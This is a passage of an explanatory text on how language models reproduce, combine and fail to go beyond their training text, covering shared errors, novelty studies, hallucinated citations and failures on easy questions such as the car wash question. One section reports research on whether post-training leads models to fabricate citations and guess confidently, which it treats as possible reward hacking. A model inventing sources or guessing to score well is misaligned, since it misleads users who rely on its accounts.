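"Share" means the probability that the writer of a text on that question is a or b. The condition holds when, on balance, the better writer on a question also writes more about it. But meeting it isn't enough. If the lawyer also knew more about plumbing and wrote most of the text on both subjects, the condition would hold, but the plumber's text would still make the model worse than the lawyer.

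Abreu and colleagues simulated this by dividing their facts into 5,000 areas and creating writers who each knew only 1% or 10% of the total. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It fell as they wrote more outside their own areas. The runs seem to have always used the most probable token. If so, they don't separate the benefit of specialisation from that of voting.

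Outside a simulation, the people who write most about a subject know most about it for some subjects but not for others. Cunningham observes that a model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but will also answer those about astrology like an astrologer. When asked in 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them as fact. Most people don't believe in astrology, but nonbelievers rarely write about what Virgos are like.

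### Shared errors

A vote can only remove errors that the voters don't share. In the ten-player example, suppose some players have the same favourite blunder and the rest keep their own. Every player still finds the best move 40% of the time, and the table shows how often the model then finds it.

| Players with the same blunder | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 82% | 100% |
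| Six | 40% | 53% | 100% |
| Seven | 40% | 46% | 0% |
| All ten | 40% | 31% | 0% |

If six players share a blunder, its total probability is 0.36, just below the best move's 0.4. If a seventh shares it, the total rises to 0.42, and a model sampled near zero temperature switches from never blundering to always blundering. The model is then worse than every player, since each of them finds the best move two times in five. Low temperature can therefore make the model repeat a common mistake every time, even though the same setting can make it play better than the weak players it was fitted to.

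Krestnikov compared the two kinds of error by training models on text in which every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. With the most probable token chosen at each step, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training on the random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rules. The random errors differed from one another, so no single wrong method was as common as the correct one.

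If Krestnikov's models had followed the mixture formula exactly, they would have given the correct solution half the probability in both versions, and all the possible wrong solutions together the other half. They gave it a little under half with the false rule. With random errors they gave it 59% at 86 million parameters, so training itself slightly favoured the correct solution, perhaps because the random errors were harder to predict. Models of up to three billion parameters gave similar results on new problems, with about 55% for random errors and 50% for the false rule. When the false rule was also more common than the truth, by 60 to 40, the models favoured it in 72% of comparisons. Krestnikov also found another kind of false rule to which the models gave somewhat less probability than the truth, for reasons that aren't clear. These are small models trained on artificial problems, but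 the results give little reason to think that predicting text is enough to remove an error that many people make consistently.

Language models can share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The voters here are models rather than writers, but models learn from much of the same text, which may be one reason they share so many mistakes.

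Temperature acts on one token at a time, so different errors can act like a shared one if they begin with the same token, just as the ten cities beginning with "San" together beat Rome. The chess models write a move character by character, beginning with the piece, such as Q for queen or N for knight. Suppose the best move in the ten-player example is a queen move and all ten blunders are different knight moves. No blunder has a probability above 0.06, but the letter N has 0.6 and Q has 0.4. As T approaches 0, the model writes N and then has only blunders to choose from, so it blunders just as it would if all ten players shared one blunder.

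*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives the general version of this. At a temperature of T, the software adds up the probabilities of all the answers that begin with a given token, then raises the total to the power 1/T. To apply the temperature to whole answers, it would have to raise each answer's probability to that power first and then add the results. At T = 0.5, the letter N would then get a weight of only 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, against 0.4² = 0.16 for Q, and the best move would be back at 82%.

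*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the sum 2 + 2 to show how this could harm reasoning. An imaginary model starts by guessing 60% of the time and by working out the sum 40% of the time. At T = 0.25, it guesses about 84% of the time, even though guessing is less likely to lead to the right answer. Karan and Du approximate the vote on whole answers by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point and usually keeping the version with the higher probability. This method made three small models much more accurate on mathematics, coding and science questions, and sometimes about as accurate as reinforcement learning made them.

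Many questions have no right answer, and for those a vote only reduces variety. Washing made up 43 of the 100 answers about what people do before leaving for work. A model that matched those people perfectly at T = 1 would stop giving other answers, such as breakfast, as T approached 0. Preference training can similarly concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, whatever the temperature.

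A vote also can't produce an answer that none of the writers would give. Zhang and colleagues say their results are about removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Cunningham similarly distinguishes beating the best person overall from beating whoever is best on each question. A model can do the first by removing noise and drawing on specialists, but Cunningham thinks it needs something more to do the second, such as the ability to combine what different people know.

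## How can a model produce combinations that no one has written?

Much of what language models write is not in any document. A model can write a recipe in the style of a police report even if its training text contains no such recipe, because it has learned about recipes and police reports from separate texts. The parts it combines can be single words, skills such as using a metaphor, or facts. The model must also have some way to make the parts fit together, since most random combinations of sensible parts are nonsense.

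### New word sequences

Even a simple program can produce word sequences that nobody has written. An n-gram program automates the method Shannon used by hand, but it usually looks at the previous two or three words instead of one. It joins short runs of words where they overlap, so its output soon differs from the original text. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, quotes such a program's imitation of Jane Austen, which includes "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". The phrase is meaningless, although any few words of it could be Austen's.

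*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of where a program using only the last two words fails. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". The last two words are the same in both, so on an even mix of them the program will be wrong at least half the time. A language model can use the "She" or "He" at the beginning. It can also apply what it learned from sentences about doctors to a sentence about dentists, because words with similar meanings have similar lists of numbers inside the model.

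*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a text is new by comparing writing by people and by models with RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. For a given minimum length, such as five words, it calculates the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of at least that length found in the collection. Suppose the longest match for "The dentist poured herself a cup of tea before work" is "poured herself a cup of tea", and none of the other words belong to a match of five words or more. With a minimum of five, four of the ten words are new. With a minimum of seven, all ten are. The paper's Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of minimum lengths.

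The researchers had five models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT, continue novels, poems and speeches from an opening sentence. The human texts scored higher on the index than the models' texts, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. For novels, the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches and searched only the 50 documents that overlapped most with each text. When matches had to be at least five words long, 57% of the words in the human texts were new, compared with 33% in the models' texts.

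So these models wrote plenty of new sequences, but fewer than professional authors. Scores varied even among bestsellers for young adults, with *The Hunger Games* scoring 35% higher than *Twilight*, so ordinary people might have done no better than the models. The models are also old. For GPT-4, whose training data went beyond RedPajama, Lu and colleagues used text by other models as the collection, and the human texts scored 30% higher. That comparison is less direct because it measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models rather than how much it copies from people.

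New sequences can also be repetitive. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) counted four-word sequences in eight million words by various models and eight million by people. The number of different sequences was 69% of the total for the models and 89% for the people. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the human text. These counts don't measure what the models copied, because a model can repeat a phrase across many answers even if the phrase is absent from the corpus.

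### Combining skills

A model can also combine skills that it has seen only in separate texts. It might learn from poems how to use metaphors, and from philosophy textbooks how to reason from premises. If a user asks for both, the model combines them because it has to choose tokens that are probable given every part of the request.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A thousand skills taken four at a time make about 41 billion sets:

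(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41.4 billion

If each set can go with any of 100 topics, there are more than four trillion combinations. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama has at most 50 billion sentences, so it is unlikely to illustrate more than a small fraction of these combinations.

Yu and colleagues based a test on this idea. A model receives a topic chosen at random from 100 and a few skills chosen at random from 101. It has to write a sensible text about the topic that illustrates every skill, in fewer sentences than there are skills. In one case the topic was duelling and the skills were self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and victory as certain as the fall of an object. He reasons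 that he is nimble because most renowned duellists are, and says that only an uneven battlefield could explain a defeat. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check it. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer questions like this themselves.

The table shows the percentage of combinations for which a model earned full marks from GPT-4, the grader, in at least one of three attempts. The harder version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name.

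| Number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harder version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

To estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new combinations, Yu and colleagues calculated how often a corpus would contain each combination by chance. In the harder version, a skill appears in at most 1.44% of RedPajama's sentences on average, and a topic in at most 0.22%. The average number of examples of a topic with five particular skills is therefore at most

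0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

At most 7% of the combinations can then have an example in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, at least five in twelve of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, the average falls to 0.001 examples per combination, so nearly all of its successes must have been new. But with four skills, the same formula allows an average of almost five examples per combination, so the 48% in the table is not evidence that the combinations were new.

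This calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Some skills probably occur together, and the formula would underestimate how common those combinations are. GPT-4's training corpus is secret and may be larger than RedPajama. A different grader, LLaMA-2, gave most models higher marks and favoured models from its own family. Even if the estimate for six skills were off by a factor of 40, half of GPT-4's successes would still be new.

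### Facts that no document states

Many documents can together imply a fact that none of them states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer such a fact during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and an unknown one called "City 50337". One statement might put it 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement gave the city's real name or country, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away.

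The distance from Sydney to City 50337 places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance is usually enough to choose between them. City 50337 is Paris. Across ten fine-tuned models and five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time when asked directly, without writing out its reasoning. It could also answer questions about the city's country and food, which the fine-tuning data did not include.

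GPT-3.5 had learned from pretraining where Paris is and what people eat there, and fine-tuning gave it distances to "City 50337". The model probably connected the two through that name. Each statement adjusted what the model associated with the name, and only the location of Paris fits all the distances. The researchers didn't look inside the model to confirm this.

In another task, a model saw only the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to identify which coin had been used to train 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

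Putting the documents in the prompt worked much less well. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the prompt contained up to 200 of the statements and the model could not write out its reasoning. People would presumably find a list of distances in front of them easier to use than thousands of distances they had read one at a time.

The experiment made the task easy by giving the model about 5,000 statements per city, all in a similar format and using the same name. In a task with no name to attach the information to, the models did better than chance but still poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to manage much more complicated tasks, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both.

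### A counterexample in geometry

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that among n points on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart is n^(1+o(1)), which means that the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. A carefully scaled square grid comes close to this limit, and most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better.

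If we treat each point in the grid as a complex number, two points are one unit apart when their difference has an absolute value of 1. In a grid with a spacing of 1/5, there are 12 such differences, including 1, i and 3/5 + 4i/5 (since 3² + 4² = 5²), so a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at a distance of one. With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36, but each unit square then holds 4,225 points instead of 25. The number of neighbours can grow without limit as the grid gets finer, but more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points.

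The grid uses a single number system, built from i and the ordinary fractions. The model's proof uses an endless sequence of larger systems called number fields, which also contain roots of other equations. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version, written and checked by nine mathematicians. Each number field forms a regular lattice in a space with f complex coordinates, where f increases from one field to the next. In these special fields, a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. The proof takes a large region of the lattice and keeps only one coordinate of each point, which gives a set of points in the plane.

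The number of points n is then at most A^f, and twice the number of unit distances is at least B^f, where A and B are constants and B is greater than A. It follows that

2 × (number of unit distances) ≥ n^(log B / log A)

The exponent contradicts the conjecture because it is greater than 1 and stays the same however large n becomes. In the version by Alon and colleagues, it is only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount above 1 is enough. ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* reports that even an improved version by the mathematician Will Sawin does better than the grid only when there are at least about 10^2,000,000 points.

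Many of the parts were old. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides the infinite sequences of number fields that keep A and B constant, and mathematicians had already used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier work. Even looking for counterexamples in number fields was not entirely new. The new parts were the use of ever larger fields for this problem and the two lemmas that made it work. The model wrote in its reasoning that the best arrangements might involve equations of enormous degree, and that "number fields deserve a closer look."

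The mathematicians were impressed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", according to ScienceAlert. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found interesting in itself. But Alon and colleagues also found parts of the argument "unnecessarily subtle". For example, the model controlled many prime numbers at once, but Sawin noticed after reading the proof that one is enough.

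### New combinations and new ideas

It is hard to say whether this was a new idea or a new combination of old ones. In The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here's why this matters beyond mathematics*, Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, suggests that people might have missed it because modern mathematicians tend to have depth rather than breadth, so a powerful technique from one field may have uses in another that nobody has noticed. Like most people, he had also expected a proof of the conjecture, and someone looking for a proof has less reason to build counterexamples. A model is trained on text about both fields and, unlike a mathematician, hasn't built a career in one of them.

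A second system somewhat supports this explanation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a group of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, reached the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. If two different models can reach it, its parts were probably fairly easy to find. But the researchers chose the problem because they knew that a counterexample existed, which helps considerably. They also describe the result as a draft that pursues the bound.

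Sceptics doubt that joining existing parts produces anything very original. Lu and colleagues compare language models to DJs, who remix existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers. They cite a finding that rules based on short word sequences could account for a transformer model's choices more than 70% of the time. They also mention the writer Ted Chiang's description of a language model as a blurry JPEG of the web. But Lu and colleagues measured wording, and a new proof can consist largely of familiar phrases.

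It can also be unclear whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. According to The Indian Express, Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come on Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), so it is unclear how well models would do on other kinds of mathematics. In late November 2026, mathematicians were still checking a claim about an even older problem, according to Brumfiel's *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (2026).

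Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training on human text doesn't set a fundamental limit. They point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games, by playing against itself, and surpassed the best human players after three days. But as they partly concede, the example mainly shows that a program can go beyond people where it can test its own attempts, because Go has clear rules and a definite winner.

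The sceptics' distinction between combinations and ideas seems less clear than it sounds. If there are trillions of ways to combine known techniques and almost all are useless, then finding one that works is most of the achievement. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved another conjecture, about covering networks with loops, that had been open for more than 50 years. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Noga Alon as saying that the proof was surprisingly short. A short proof that specialists had missed for decades was presumably hard to find, even if it only combined known techniques. But neither case shows a model inventing a whole new field, which some sceptics would want to see.

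### References that don't exist

Unlike a proof, a reference can fit together perfectly and still be false, because it depends on what somebody published. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chat assistants for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Llama gave a different title, from MIT in 2007, and ChatGPT gave a third. All three sound like dissertations in his field, but none had the right title or year.

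The models produced these titles much as GPT-4 produced the duellist. They had learned what dissertation titles look like and which words belong to this field, and they combined the two into something plausible. Such errors may be unavoidable when a model goes beyond the corpus. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that found that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

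Their own argument begins with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the answers are valid and the other half are random errors. A language model can serve as the judge if you count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a higher probability than it would have if all the probability were spread evenly over the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, approximately,

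share of generated answers that are errors ≥ 2 × share of answers misjudged

If the judge can do no better than a coin toss, it misjudges half the answers, and nearly everything the model generates is wrong. This is roughly what happens with the birthday of someone who never appears in the corpus, because birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn.

The bound has two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The second is small when the model is calibrated, which here means that the answers it gives a high probability appear about as often in real text as in the text it generates. Training on cross-entropy pushes a base model towards calibration. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly because people rarely write that.

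### Facts seen once

To estimate how many facts a corpus leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to an unrecorded species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A base model should get at least about that many wrong.

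The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so these are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. They matter because they indicate how many others are missing. The full bound on the error rate is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms add up to only about one percentage point.

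An earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), discussed references to articles that don't exist and mentioned lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing invented cases. References fit the theory less well than birthdays, since a title has some connection to its author and subject. But famous papers appear in thousands of bibliographies and obscure ones in very few, which would explain why models invent references mainly when they have to cite less famous work.

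The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program could answer only the questions covered by a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to the rest, but it wouldn't be calibrated in their sense.

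### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could presumably use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at most. When a test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing a birthday at random scores better on average, because the guess is right once in 365 times. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

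"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including in each question the confidence a model needs to answer it. If the threshold is t, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the same calculation gives 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

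*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models which favour long and confident answers encourage guessing, as the benchmarks do. *I-CALM* (2026) builds on the same argument to encourage models to abstain without retraining them. But the claim about benchmarks is weaker than the theorem about pretraining, because it shows that guessing is the best strategy for a high score, but not that developers' pursuit of high scores made the models guess.

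*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested models with 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in base models and 56.7% after post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models, but not in the three base models in the original comparison. Asking for a longer answer without citations had less effect.

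This suggests that post-training contributes a great deal to invented references, beyond what the theorem about pretraining predicts. Naboulsi expected that if rewards for answers that look well sourced were the cause, the increase would be greatest where fabrication is most tempting, but it wasn't. The post-trained models may simply have been following instructions to give citations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

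The study is a single-author preprint that used freely available models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Only one person labelled the examples that Naboulsi used to check the automatic judge. The judge also sometimes failed to find real works, so some of the rates are probably too high. Establishing that rewards cause models to invent references would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the references change too.

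## Why do models miss questions that people find easy?

In February 2026, people on social media began asking chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Opper AI, an AI vendor, then put the question to 53 models. *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* reports that 42 answered "walk" on the first try. Of the 11 that answered "drive", only five did so consistently over ten more runs. GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of its ten runs, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Some of the explanations were even stranger than the answers. In Opper AI's raw results, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking will let you "easily transport your car to the wash".

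Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" when they had to pick between the same two options. More than a quarter chose "walk", so it is a common human answer too, but about four in five models gave it.

It isn't obvious why so many models fail the car wash question, since cars and short distances are ordinary topics. Models miss some other easy questions for clearer reasons, which help narrow down what goes wrong in this one.

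### Letters and tokens

A person who reads "strawberry" sees ten letters. A model might receive it as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and look up a list of numbers for each one. The list for "berry" doesn't explicitly show that the token contains two r's. The model can learn some spelling from dictionaries and from text that spells words out, but it has to recall the letters because it can't see them. Many models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" until fairly recently, as Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) note in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*.

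Malek and colleagues gave seven models short paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked them to count one word or one letter. A model passed if at least one of its five attempts was correct. All seven passed on at least 95% of the paragraphs when counting a word, but six of them passed on only 5% to 30% when counting a letter. Tokens are probably only part of the reason. Most letters also occur far more often in a paragraph than most words do, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handles each occurrence correctly 99% of the time will count 100 of them without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

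The seventh model, OpenAI's o1, counted the letters correctly in every paragraph. It is a reasoning model, which means it learned through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Spelling out a word gives each letter its own token, and the model can then count those tokens. But two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, counted correctly in only 5% and 15% of the paragraphs.

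All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Models from 2026 still process text as tokens, so they face the same obstacle, though the best can presumably get around it at least as well as o1 did.

### The pull of common answers

When a model is uncertain, it tends to give an answer that is common in text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to count the letters in two strings, one with 30 letters and one with 29. GPT-4 answered 30 both times, a number that people write much more often than 29.

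A simplified calculation shows how this could happen:

odds of 30 over 29 = (how much more common 30 is) × (how much better 30 fits the string)

Suppose "30" is five times as common as "29", and the model's imperfect reading of the string favours 29, the correct answer, by two to one. The odds are then 5 × 1/2, or 2.5 to 1, in favour of 30, so a preference for common continuations, which helps the model predict text, leads it to miscount. If the model could count well enough to favour 29 by a thousand to one, the odds would be 200 to 1 in favour of 29, and the frequency of the numbers would hardly matter.

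McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks to see how much this matters. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Each task's procedure is the same whatever the words are, so someone working with pencil and paper would probably show a much smaller difference.

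GPT-4 did better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. A cipher with a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than one with a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. For the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), gave some of the tasks to a preview version of o1, which did much better than earlier models on the rare ones. For instance, it correctly made acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the second letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.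 This fits the calculation, because working through the steps gives a model better evidence, so frequency has less influence on the answer.

### Riddles with a condition changed

A whole text can have the same effect if the model has seen it often enough. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so that the story no longer needs a trick, and altered 29 other riddles in the same way. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times on every version. They also tested 100 people on three original and three altered riddles each, excluding answers to riddles that people already knew.

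| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered a plain question as if it had a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake of taking a real riddle literally.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that remembered a riddle better were more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve its altered version. This is good evidence that the familiar text causes the errors, since otherwise remembering the original should not make a model worse at the altered version.

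The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first, but reasoning models have the same problem, according to Malek and colleagues. One of the 97 puzzles they altered is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

Each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by 0 or 3. For two colours to disappear, both numbers have to reach zero, so they must start a multiple of 3 apart. The numbers 13, 15 and 17 are 2 or 4 apart, so the answer is no. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. They can pair off with the 15 yellow ones, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

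Leading models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the much easier versions, sometimes by repeating steps from the harder solution. Every model did better when Malek and colleagues kept the logic of the easy version and changed the story, for example to football fans who switch teams. So the models could often do the reasoning, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle led them to make mistakes.

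*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop on altered puzzles across 11 models, and finds that prompts asking for structured thinking reduce the drop but don't eliminate it. Some 2026 models still have the problem, at least when they answer without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had much less trouble than the others, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

### Why models say to walk

The car wash question is new, but it resembles many older questions about whether to walk or drive somewhere nearby, and the usual answer to those is to walk. To test whether this resemblance explains the failure, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities that seven open models assigned to "walk" and "drive" for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for washing a car and for going to a coffee shop.

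A model that takes proper account of the car should choose "drive" at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking fell as the distance grew, in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee. The six models that got the original question wrong switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The car did make some difference. Li and colleagues scored each model's preference as

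s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so a positive score favours walking. The scores for the car wash were lower than those for coffee by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that usually said "drive", scored only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, which means odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. Subtracting its average difference of 2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for driving. The other models favoured walking short distances so strongly that the car wasn't enough to change the answer. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right mainly because it favoured walking less in general.

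A right answer can therefore be misleading, so Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the best choice. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They tested ten models on these questions, in the versions available in July 2026. When something had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, the models' answers took account of it 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the answer was to drive only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right on 47% of all questions with this kind of requirement, but two models made almost no mistakes on them.

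In 12% to 39% of trials, the models made the opposite mistake and acted on a requirement that no longer applied. The people who rated the questions did this about 10% of the time, but the comparison somewhat favors them because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed almost no real requirements but acted on one that didn't apply 18% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart slightly better than the raters did.

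Models may also lack the relevant knowledge, since people rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that models usually have the knowledge but fail to use it. They built 1,145 tasks that can't be done as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, and added numbers that encourage models to calculate an answer. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this trap in 54.8% of the tasks. The researchers selected tasks that made a model fail, so the result doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

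When Wu and colleagues asked models about the underlying facts separately from the task, the models often answered correctly. But these follow-up questions concerned cases in which a model had detected the problem and proceeded anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of all tasks. The answers are weaker evidence about cases in which the model did not detect the problem.

If models have the knowledge, the right prompt might bring it out. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no further instructions, the model never said to drive. When it had to set out the situation and the task before recommending anything, it said to drive 85% of the time. Giving it facts about the user's car and where it was parked instead raised the rate from zero to only 30%. Writing down the goal first probably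 helps because the model then predicts its answer from text that includes the need to get the car washed.

This fix is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction worked 100 times out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but only 0% and 30% of the time inside two long prompts written for a real product. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell the paired questions apart, and only slightly. Asking for step-by-step thinking made almost no difference, though some of these models already reason by default. A prompt that makes a model say "drive" may just make it more cautious in general. Wu and colleagues report large gains from simple prompts, but all their tasks contain a trap, so a model that objected to everything would score well.

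The failure persisted in mid-2026, though it varied widely between models. In a later poll of 35 models, Opper AI's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving.

### Facts learned in one direction

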